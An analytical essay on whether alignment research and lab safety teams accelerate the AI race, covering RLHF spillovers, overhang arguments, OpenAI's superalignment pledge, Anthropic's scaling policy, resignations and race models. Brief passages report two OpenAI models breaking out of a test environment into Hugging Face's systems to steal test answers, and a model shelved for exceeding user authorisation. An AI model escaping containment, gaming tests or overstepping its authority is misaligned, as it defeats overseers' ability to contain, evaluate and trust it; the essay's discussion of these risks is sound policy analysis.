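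The proposed test would have missed both of the main spillovers described so far. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 but did worse on several standard benchmarks, so the test would have classed RLHF as improving safety while somewhat reducing capability, and overlooked its commercial value. Olsson and colleagues' paper on induction heads offered no new method to test, and its spillover came only when another team designed H3.

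Safety researchers also tend to check whether their methods reduce a model's general ability, rather than whether they improve it. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly lowered general ability, but not methods that raised it. That makes sense if the aim is for labs to adopt the methods. Publishing the gains as well would take very little extra work.

Even with good measurements, researchers would need to know what counts as a favourable balance. In this report's invented units, a project is worth doing if

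$$\frac{\text{alignment progress added}}{\text{years lost}} > \text{alignment progress per year in the time lost}$$

For the project in the first section that added half a unit and lost three months, the left-hand side is 2, twice the field's one unit a year. But the lost months come at the end, just before dangerous systems arrive. If the field were making four units a year by then, perhaps with help from AI researchers, the same project would do more harm than good.

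### The share-of-labour estimate

Christiano doubts that spillover is usually large enough to matter. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that incidental capabilities progress from safety research should be a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and are not trying to speed it up. Each additional person also adds less when many are already working on the same thing.

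Suppose that 3% of a lab's staff work on safety, and that each adds a fifth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does. Together they would speed up progress by about 0.6%, or 11 days over five years. If doubling the number of researchers raised the speed of progress by only 40%, the gain would be about half as large.

If the alignment field makes steady progress, losing eleven days, or 0.6% of its time, reduces what it achieves by 0.6%. The safety staff's work is therefore justified if it contributes more than 0.6% of the field's progress, which seems very likely.

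The 3% is close to the share in the summary of Olson's column. The share was once lower. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team when the company had about 400 staff. But the one-fifth is invented, and the estimate depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. It would rise from 11 days to about three and a half months if it included the 500 or more post-training staff whom Arb Research associates with iterative alignment and assumed that each contributes as much to capabilities as anyone else. Most of them would be doing the same job if nobody had ever funded alignment research, so that funding is probably not responsible for their contribution to capabilities.

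A more serious problem is that the estimate is an average, and a single exceptional project can matter more than all the others. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, the estimates in the argument between Christiano and Habryka would put RLHF's share between four days and eight weeks. Eight weeks is five times the illustrative total for all of a lab's safety staff over five years. Christiano accepts that the details of a particular case can overturn his general expectation, though he doesn't think they do for RLHF. Habryka thinks effects of this kind tend to be heavy-tailed, meaning a few cases account for most of the total.

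A funder can allow for this by adding the chance of another exception. A one-in-ten chance of losing eight weeks would add about six days to the expected loss, which is still not much. But if a proposed project could remove a major commercial bottleneck, such as the lack of a reliable way to grade research or legal strategy, the average for all safety researchers is irrelevant, and the funder should estimate the loss from that project directly.

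Habryka says he warned for two years before ChatGPT that RLHF was pushing on such a bottleneck. As he remembered it, Christiano replied that if RLHF were so valuable commercially, more capabilities researchers would already be working on it. That is normally a sensible inference, but it assumes that capabilities teams notice good opportunities quickly, and Gopher and ChatGPT suggest they sometimes didn't.

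### Would someone else have done it anyway?

A common defence of safety work with spillovers is that somebody else would soon have made the same advance. One critic of Christiano's post thought this gave him a dilemma. If others would have done RLHF anyway, his work had no effect, and if they wouldn't have, it was harmful because it sped up capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently matters, and that this is the main kind of effect anything in science and engineering has. He added that if the work did speed up capabilities, that harm should be weighed against the benefits, since most things have some negative effects.

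This reply is right, but it limits what the defence can achieve. Suppose a project adds half a unit of alignment progress and loses two months, or 0.17 units, for a net gain of 0.33. If a rival would have produced the same work a little later, both the progress and the loss shrink. Cutting each by two thirds leaves a net gain of 0.11. The same discount makes a harmful project less harmful but can't make it beneficial.

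The defence can justify an otherwise harmful project only if the capabilities gain was more replaceable than the safety gain. This may often be true, because far more people work on capabilities. But researchers have to show it for their own project, and they have a motive to believe it. A commenter on *What just happened?* called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to treat the good effects of one's work as counterfactual but not the bad ones. Habryka raised a similar complaint about RLHF, recalling that people working on it had told him it would probably not happen without them. That makes it hard to argue afterwards that ChatGPT would have appeared on much the same schedule without their work.

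Ngo compares arguments about marginal impact to a fund manager's promise to stay in a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. The manager could be right, but everyone else in the market is making the same calculation, and the money they put in makes the bubble bigger. Safety researchers who each expect to be replaceable are in the same position.

### The overhang argument

Another defence is that early progress can make later progress slower and less dangerous. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, meaning unused potential, such as spare computing power or untried methods, that could later produce a sudden jump. He thought people would underestimate AI for longer, then rush in when they realised their mistake. He made the same argument about language models that act as agents, where he thought low investment was leaving "dry tinder". He also thought the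 world would be much better off if the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because it is harder to increase spending suddenly from a higher level.

The argument depends on which input to progress is slowest. Suppose dangerous systems need chips that will not exist until 2035 and training methods that take five years to develop. Researchers who start on the methods in 2026 will finish in 2031, and those who start in 2030 will finish in 2035, but dangerous systems arrive in 2035 either way. The early start gives society four more years to get used to less powerful systems. But if the chips already exist and the methods are the slow part, starting four years earlier makes dangerous systems arrive four years earlier.

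Ngo objects in *What just happened?* that people defend speeding up every input in this way, by assuming that some other input, often unnamed, will set the pace. He gives examples of people in AI safety who have argued for better algorithms, more investment, wider public understanding, easier American visas for AI researchers and a European AI project. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is always whatever nobody in AI safety has yet decided to work on.

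The strongest candidate was the supply of chips, because factories take years to build. Ngo doubts this now that AI is redirecting enormous amounts of capital. By one figure he cites, AI investment made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a possible overhang of computing power. Ngo stopped believing this when he heard that Altman planned to raise huge sums for new chip factories, which would have added to the computing power that the algorithms were supposed to use up.

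Some safety researchers also now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress no longer has to wait for more chips. Ngo doesn't expect one, but he argues that anyone who does must give up the idea that chips would have limited the pace, and so can't use it to excuse speeding up everything else. Even Sam Marks, who defends the early RLHF work, thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

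Some overhang arguments may still be right. At any one time, some input probably limits progress, and speeding up the others may then do little harm. But these arguments can't all be right at once, so anyone who makes one should say which input they expect to be the slowest and what evidence would change their mind. Ngo wants it to become normal for people to state publicly the beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it when events disprove them.

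### Has the distinction lost its meaning?

Ngo concludes from this history that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important, but he says he gave up trying to save the distinction because no widely used definition of alignment research now picks out work that is reliably good for the world. He blames the habit of justifying research by its expected consequences. People can claim that almost any project prevents an overhang or buys time for later work, so those who want to do something prestigious can usually find a safety argument for it.

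He proposes judging research by whether it aims at deep scientific understanding and whether the people doing it have integrity. He also thinks researchers should choose as though they were choosing for many others, since others will copy them or reason the same way.

Marks agrees that research doesn't divide neatly into the two categories, but he draws nearly the opposite lesson. He argues that if studying alignment properly means asking questions about capabilities, avoiding those questions will produce bad science. He also distrusts research that aims at understanding without a practical test, because researchers can then easily mistake a fashionable idea for progress.

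Marks's main reply is that Ngo counts the harms and almost takes for granted that the benefits are near zero. Marks lists ways things could have gone worse. AI systems could already be causing far more havoc. They could lack the readable text that roughly narrates their thinking and makes them easier to monitor. Or they could be good only at tasks that a computer can score, and therefore useless for investigating other AI systems. He thinks building AI out of language models, which safety researchers encouraged, probably did a lot to prevent all three.

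Ngo answers that much has gone better than he expected, but mostly through luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. This is a fair warning, but it applies equally to his own side, because if nobody can estimate the benefits of prosaic alignment research, nobody can show that its harms were greater. Ngo accepts this, and says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. His case is therefore about whom to trust, and a funder can't use it to decide whether a particular project is worth its side effects.

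The historical record is also biased because it leaves out the spillovers that researchers prevented. Jan Kulveit's group in Prague, Alignment of Complex Systems, spent part of an early 2023 retreat discussing why language models would benefit from somewhere to write down their thinking and from software to organise their work. The group saw these as easy ways to make AI more capable, so it published nothing about them. Kulveit says it got almost no credit for this, and for a time had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo tells a similar story about an independent researcher known as Janus, who knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model reason step by step, more than a year before it became mainstream. Published work alone therefore makes safety researchers seem less careful than they were. Kulveit's account also suggests that funders have tended to reward the less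 careful ones.

### The case for alignment work that sells

Some people see commercial value as an advantage because companies will voluntarily adopt a safety method that also improves their products. They consider RLHF the best evidence. The major labs now use it or something close to it because their products would be worse without it, whatever the labs think about the long-term danger. Supporters want governments to treat alignment research as an investment in competitiveness, since politicians who are wary of regulation may still pay for more reliable AI. They compare it to solar power, which spread much faster once it was cheap.

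Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that future developers will decide which safety features to include by comparing costs and benefits, so research that makes a feature cheaper now makes its adoption more likely later. They cite an old report on aircraft development, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. If that holds for AI, it is better to have safety methods ready before labs settle on a design. Otherwise labs may leave them out, as most published recipes for reasoning models did with the step-by-step grading that OpenAI tested in 2023.

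Companies already have a reason to fix faults that their customers notice. Replying to Marks on LessWrong, the commenter Raemon argued that safety researchers therefore gain little by fixing these legible problems sooner. The companies would fix them eventually, and the world would then have just as long to benefit from the solutions. Working on them would also leave fewer people for the illegible problems, which are hard to explain and have no obvious commercial value. Raemon assumes that commercially useful safety work is probably worse than useless unless someone gives a specific reason to think otherwise.

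Another commenter thought this went too far. A problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on without being obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution. If nobody is going to wait, solving it earlier could matter a great deal. The commenter accepted the weaker claim that researchers have less counterfactual effect on legible problems than they would naively expect, and added that making hidden problems easier to see is therefore especially valuable.

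The weaker version seems right, and a final invented example shows what it means for funding. Method A makes products better, so every lab adopts it. It adds 0.1 units of alignment progress but loses two weeks, worth 0.04 units, for a net gain of 0.06. Method B makes models more expensive to run and has no spillover. It would add 0.5 units if every lab used it, but only three in ten choose to, so it adds 0.15. B is still the better investment, and its advantage grows if a government makes it compulsory. But if only one lab in ten would use B voluntarily, it would add 0.05, and A would be slightly better.

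## Do safety teams inside AI companies legitimize the race?

A safety team can help its employer without making a model more capable or easier to sell. It might attract staff who would otherwise stay away, reassure governments and investors, make AI products acceptable to the public, or give employees a reason to keep their criticism to themselves. Critics of the labs often call all of these effects "legitimization", but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

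### Recruiting people who would otherwise stay away

The main evidence for this effect comes from people who took the jobs. In *What just happened?*, Ngo admits that prestige and power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans to put advertising in ChatGPT, and wrote that she had once believed she could help the people building AI get ahead of the problems it would create.

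AI companies also recruit researchers by appealing to safety. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, announced a team to prevent this, and asked excellent machine learning researchers to join. In his 2025 talk *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal*, Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute says such jobs can offer a seductive combination of enormous pay, enjoyable technical problems, and friends who believe you are tackling one of the most important problems facing humanity.

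Few people dispute that some people join labs for safety reasons. Recruiting them speeds up the race only if they do more for capabilities than whoever would otherwise have filled the job. That is plausible for the alignment-minded researchers who worked on WebGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, but much less so for someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour. A survey could help settle the question by asking capabilities staff whether they would have accepted the same offer from a company with no safety team.

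### Reassuring governments and investors

OpenAI's 2023 announcement promised 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, which reassured some well-informed outsiders. The blog Astral Codex Ten took the promise as strong evidence that OpenAI really cared about alignment, because the company was committing "more resources than would be worth spending on a posture", according to a wiki page on *Ilya Sutskever*, who co-led the team. Spending on that scale would be a good sign, but making the promise required almost no spending. Shapira was not persuaded, and within weeks of the announcement argued for a halt in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

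The evidence that safety teams reassure governments is weaker. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Officials intervened even though both companies had well-known safety teams. The government's stated objection to a pause also doesn't depend on labs having safety teams. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that America can't pause because China won't.

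Safety teams could still affect particular bills by reassuring legislators. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accuses tech companies of sending one message in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, which Axios also reports, is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states. A lobbyist might well argue that a company with a strong safety team doesn't need outside auditors. But Bores's complaint doesn't show that anyone made this argument, and companies without safety teams also lobby against regulation. Someone could check by counting how often legislators in committee hearings cite a lab's own safety work as a reason to oppose a bill.

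Investors seldom publish their reasons, so how safety teams affect their decisions is largely guesswork. Anthropic markets itself as a company committed to reliable and understandable AI, but that marketing may be aimed mostly at customers.

### Making products acceptable

Nielsen describes this mechanism in the most detail. He points out that RLHF pleased governments and the media as well as users, because it made ChatGPT much more polite. He calls most alignment research "market-supplied safety", since companies have their own reasons to keep each generation of systems roughly in line with what the public will accept. He expects the benefits to be real and people who warn of catastrophe to keep seeming wrong in the short term, while dangerous capabilities build up faster than institutions learn to handle them.

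Ngo describes a field of work at the labs that one might call product safety or, less charitably, brand safety. At OpenAI it began with attempts to stop early users of GPT-2 from generating pornographic text, especially about children. Most of the alignment researchers there saw it as a step towards guardrails against much larger dangers.

Critics argue that, apart from any commercial spillover, safety work legitimizes the race because well-behaved products remove a source of public alarm. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Later that month, more than a thousand lab employees publicly asked the US government for help in preparing for a slowdown. Visible failures apparently create pressure, so safety work that prevents small failures but misses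 large hidden ones could leave society with fewer warnings. Preventing small failures also protects the people they would have hurt, and few critics of the labs would want to give that up.

Nielsen goes much further and says that many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction, or a similar catastrophe, more likely. His argument depends on his view that the main danger is the power of advanced AI, whoever controls it. He thinks such systems could help people discover cheap technologies capable of killing most of humanity, and that armies or cults would build versions without the guardrails. On that view, even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would still be likely to end in disaster, so alignment research has much less safety benefit to weigh against its side effects. Anyone who thinks the greatest danger is that AI systems will escape human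 control should rate that benefit much higher.

### Discouraging insiders from criticizing their employer

Ngo blames much of what went wrong on a fear of publicly criticising powerful people. He found no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there, only an endorsement of its safety team. Ngo thinks this let outsiders treat Christiano's reputation as support for the company's overall strategy. He says he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better. He also admits that he strongly downvoted a LessWrong post on the subject because he feared alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI.

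OpenAI's contracts gave people a more concrete reason to keep quiet. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that departing staff had to sign agreements allowing the company to take back their vested shares if they criticised it, or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Anthropic also had to change its standard terms. In a statement on *Habryka’s Shortform Feed*, the company said it was not there "to play games with AI safety using legal contracts", and pointed to an anonymous line for staff to report breaches of its safety policy.

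These contracts were not specific to safety researchers, so having a safety team didn't cause this silence. But having one may give staff another reason to stay quiet. Someone who believes she is reducing the risk of extinction from inside a company has more to lose by angering it than someone who is there for the money. Nielsen also argues that as the labs grow, they spend more on alignment, and people begin to confuse the size of this work with its importance. He has heard staff at the major companies say that only people there can contribute meaningfully to safety.

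### What became of the 20% pledge

OpenAI's wording left a lot open. It promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the Superalignment team which of several readings was right:

- 20% in each of the four years
- 5% a year for four years
- 1% or 2% a year for three years, with most of the total in the fourth

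The amount was also fixed at its July 2023 level. If OpenAI's total computing power had doubled every year, a team that received the full 20% at the start would have had 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Its quarterly budgets were far smaller, and senior staff routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team did publish experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

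That figure matches the third reading, so OpenAI could have claimed to be on schedule. OpenAI had also said that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work. It made neither argument to Kahn and did not answer his request for comment. In any case, OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into the four years, which left nobody to receive the large final share.

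Office politics seem to have played a part. Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had the standing to win arguments over computing power. Five thought the shortage worsened in his absence, while another said it had existed from the start. Jan Leike, the other co-leader, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was reassigning them.

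OpenAI said it was moving the researchers into its wider research organisation. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the case for the change seriously but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers may well learn more by working alongside the people who train the models. But outsiders can ask about a separate team's staff and budget, and the merger made both much harder to trace.

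An earlier dispute of this kind concerned OpenAI's charter, which promised that if a careful rival came close to building general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. The New Yorker, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, reported that Amodei made this clause his top safety demand when Microsoft was negotiating to invest. Altman agreed, but Amodei then found a provision in the deal that let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

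### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of increasingly capable models. In its statement on contracts, Anthropic had cited the policy as one way it departed from standard corporate practice for the sake of its mission. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports and dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

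The condition makes the reasoning fairly clear. If Anthropic stopped while its rivals were level with it, they would continue, and companies that might be less careful would have the leading systems. Experts gave Nolan much the same explanation in July for why lab employees wanted the government to step in.

The argument may be right, but it applied just as well when Anthropic made the promise, since it had strong competitors then. A commitment to pause is easy to keep while a company has adequate safeguards and hard to keep once it doesn't, which is when the commitment is meant to bind. Anthropic was at least open about the change, and a company that knows it won't stop alone misleads people less by saying so. OpenAI left its pledge in place and didn't deliver. Anthropic's openness didn't end the loss of trust, however. In September, The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*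 (2026) was still reporting that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks.

Research on other industries gives some reason to expect broken promises like these. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared how large technology companies fund academic research with the earlier conduct of the tobacco industry. They argued that both used funding to look socially responsible, to influence the questions scientists asked and to find academics receptive to their views. The comparison fits the labs' grants to outside researchers better than it fits their own safety staff, whose employer is publicly known. Tobacco companies paid for research that cast doubt on the harm their products did, whereas safety researchers at the labs often describe the danger in stronger terms than people outside do.

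### Insiders who warn, and a launch that OpenAI cancelled

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, published on 28 July 2026, is the largest example of insiders speaking out. More than 1,200 employees of the leading labs had signed it by the next day, and Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, later put the number at about 1,337. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who runs safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

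This is hard to reconcile with the idea that working at a lab makes people quiet. Still, the statement did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later but did not want a pause now. It also takes little courage to sign something your chief executive has signed. The statement does let a company show concern while continuing to race, but seeing it as legitimization at its most effective seems too harsh. If governments did build the tools, a slowdown would become easier to agree and enforce, and someone who only wanted to look good would have little reason to ask for that.

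Some of the warnings in September went further. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Axios quoted him alongside Pachocki, who had written that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Statements like these probably alarm more people than they reassure, though hearing a company's staff say they are worried and trying their best can also be very reassuring.

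At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The release had real commercial value, and OpenAI would probably have gone ahead with it if nobody there had been testing for this, so the decision is good evidence that safety work can restrain a lab.

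The cancelled release is not conclusive evidence, because a purely commercial company might have made the same decision. A model that exceeds its authority is a bad product and a legal risk, particularly two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Cancelling a public release also doesn't prevent a lab from using the model internally or training the next one, and labs tend to put spare computing power to other uses, as OpenAI did in August.

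### Whether to resign

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying that many senior people soften their language in the press but express fear in private. Shortly before this, Ngo had complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier of AI capabilities.

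According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, the new development was that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, reported a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days. Calls for a slowdown from the chief executives of AI companies added to the surge, so nobody can say how much of it Coxon caused.

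Under the invented numbers used earlier, a slowdown would add ten units of alignment progress, so raising the chance of one by a percentage point is worth 0.1 units. An average member of a field of 620 researchers contributes about 0.0016 units a year. She would therefore do more good by resigning than by working another year if her resignation raised the chance of a slowdown by just one fiftieth of a percentage point. Most resignations probably don't do even that, since each gets less attention than the one before. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February saying that the team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". Coverage of his departure did not report a comparable wave of endorsements from his colleagues.

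The case against resigning in protest is that the people who care most leave, so the company becomes less careful. Sutskever's absence had roughly this effect on the Superalignment team. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike, when he left, told the remaining staff he was counting on them to change the culture. The argument is much stronger for safety researchers than for people like Coxon, who worked on pretraining. His departure did not reduce Anthropic's safety work and may have slowed its capabilities work very slightly.

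Working at an AI company also gives a later resignation its force. When Ngo praised Daniel Kokotajlo's integrity, Kulveit replied that Kokotajlo became famous by joining OpenAI, leaving on principle and then speaking out, and would have struggled to get noticed if he had had the foresight never to join. Ngo thinks that he and Kokotajlo learned a great deal at OpenAI about dealing with people who act in bad faith, but that most alignment researchers there got worse at it. Another commenter was glad that Kokotajlo had worked there but would advise the average graduate of a safety training programme against it. People who join a company in order to expose it later will mostly end up helping it.

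Staff can also stay and speak publicly. A LessWrong post from September 2025, narrated on the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2025), criticised the usual strategy of quietly improving things from within. It urged safety researchers to say publicly that a saner world would coordinate not to build dangerously powerful AI until people knew how to do it safely. Hubinger said something close to this a year later and kept his job.

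### Marks and Ngo on weapons and medics

Marks, whose team at Anthropic works on scalable oversight, acknowledged to Ngo that he is following much the same policy as Christiano and Leike. He said he should reconsider his career if their choices made things worse, but he isn't yet convinced that they did.

Ngo answered with a comparison to the years before the First World War. In his version, everyone is building arms factories, and at many of the most important points a person stands under a banner marked "SAFETY" and fluently explains why their work will help to calm things down. Marks thought this applied mainly to people who want to help one particular company win. He compared others to medics, who wish the war would stop but treat the wounded while it lasts. He also offered a less flattering comparison, to engineers who improve the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing this will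 make their army more effective.

Marks checks his motives by asking how he would feel if every rival could read his research. If he would be pleased, he probably isn't doing it to help Anthropic win. He concedes that he has been publishing less. Some of the work is mundane or too closely tied to Anthropic's private training methods. Some makes models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about the commercial race.

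Ngo liked the comparison to weapons engineers and expected that they would have trouble publishing too. He imagined a group that, in 1905, sees the war coming and talks so much about its horrors that the great powers set up new weapons departments. The group's leaders join these departments and design weapons so accurate that they attract hundreds of billions of dollars. The group then can't act together, because nobody can tell which members are trying to prevent the war and which are making excuses.

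Marks's check would catch a researcher who was secretly working for Anthropic's advantage, but published research can reassure outsiders just as well as secret research, perhaps better. Ngo's story works only if the group could have prevented the war by staying out of the weapons departments. A medic who is sure the war will go on regardless has no reason to stop treating the wounded. The disagreement is largely about how likely a halt to the race is and how much safety teams could have done to bring it about.

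### Telling a restraint from a reassurance

Nielsen proposes that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. This question is useful for someone choosing a job, but it counts against nearly all alignment research at a lab, however good. Some of that research is hard to do outside a lab because, as OpenAI points out, independent researchers often can't get the frontier models and computing power required. Funders and legislators also need to tell one lab's safety team from another's, and the question does little to help them.

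The most informative sign that a safety team has influence is a decision to give up something the commercial staff wanted because of a danger customers would not have noticed. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra meets the first part of this test but perhaps not the second. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until after ChatGPT came out may be a better example, because it let OpenAI reach the market first and customers were not complaining about a product they had never seen.

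It also matters who can overrule the team and whether anyone outside would find out. Anthropic's anonymous reporting line lets staff say that the company has broken its safety policy, but is much less useful when the company changes the policy. An outside body that could block the change would be a stronger check. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a famous leader and a public promise, but still repeatedly lost arguments over its computing budget. Outsiders learned this from anonymous sources after the team was disbanded.

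A company that wants credit for a pledge can state the total, the share and the amount due each year, so that others can check it. It can also lobby for the rules its own researchers ask for. If more than a thousand employees want the government to build tools for slowing AI down while their employers lobby against audits, the lobbying is a better guide than the employees' views to what the companies will do.

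Individuals can make themselves easier to judge in the same way, by following Ngo's advice to say publicly what their decisions depend on. A safety researcher could have written in 2023 that she would leave if her team got less than 5% of the company's computing power. She and her employer would then have known by the following spring whether that condition had been met.

All of these signs favour teams that object in public. A safety team that quietly talks its company out of a dangerous experiment may look to outsiders just like a team that never objected. Labs could help by publishing, perhaps after a year's delay, a list of the launches and experiments their safety staff opposed and what the company decided in each case.

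## Can better safety research make a race more dangerous?

An alignment project that has no capabilities spillover and does nothing for a lab's reputation could still leave the world less safe if developers respond to it by taking more risks. People who feel safer tend to behave less carefully, which is called risk compensation. For example, motorists whose cars have anti-lock brakes have driven closer to the car in front.

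In *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, Modeling Cooperation writes that risk compensation, in which people respond to safety improvements by taking more risks, usually cancels only part of the benefit, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets. It argues that new technologies such as AI differ because companies will accept more risk to beat their rivals.

### Speed and risk per unit of speed

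An invented example shows how much developers would have to speed up to cancel a safety gain. Let

$$\text{total risk} = \text{speed} \times \text{risk per unit of speed}$$

If developers move at a speed of 2 and each unit of speed carries a 10% risk of disaster, total risk is 20%. If alignment research then halves the risk per unit to 5%, total risk falls to 10% at the same speed. It returns to 20% if developers speed up to 4, and rises to 25% if they speed up to 5. Total risk is higher than before only if speed more than doubles.

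Faster development can cancel small safety improvements more easily than large ones. If research cuts the risk per unit by 10%, developers need to go only 11% faster to undo the gain, but if it cuts the risk by 90%, they would have to go ten times as fast. Even when total risk doesn't rise, doubling the speed halves the time left to prepare.

Safety research can also increase danger if developers overestimate how much it reduces risk. Suppose they will accept a total risk of 20%, and they believe new research has halved the risk per unit of speed from 10% to 5%, so they double their speed from 2 to 4. If the research only cut the risk per unit to 8%, total risk is now 32%. This is a particular worry with methods such as RLHF, which fix visible faults but may leave hidden ones in place.

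The formula doesn't explain why developers would speed up, or by how much. Researchers have built formal models of races to answer that.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, set by luck, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. The losing teams' safety levels don't affect the risk.

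Three numbers describe the race:

- $n$ is the number of teams.
- $\mu$ is the range of possible capabilities. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$, so a high $\mu$ means that skill counts for much more than skimping on precautions.
- $e$ is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0, it doesn't care who builds the AI. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

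A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, and this matters more to a team that hates losing. But if it would have won anyway, it has only made a disaster more likely. The model settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e \times n}$$

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

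The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race with $\mu = 1$, where dropping every precaution moves a team ahead by as much as the gap between the most and least capable teams possible.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
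| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When two teams know nothing about capabilities, lowering the enmity between them from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk completely. Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead.

The model has no separate variable for alignment research, but research that halves the speed a team gives up for each precaution has the same effect as doubling $\mu$. In the first column of risks, with enmity at 1, this lowers the risk from 50% to zero with two teams and from 80% to 60% with five. Armstrong and colleagues found that a higher $\mu$ reduces risk in every case in their model. The teams are all racing to build the same AI, so a team that becomes safer has no more powerful system to move on to.

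### When safety improvements raise total risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states competing over a technology such as military AI, and lets each choose how powerful a system to deploy. The three researchers call the paper preliminary.

1. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and some chance of moving up in each period.
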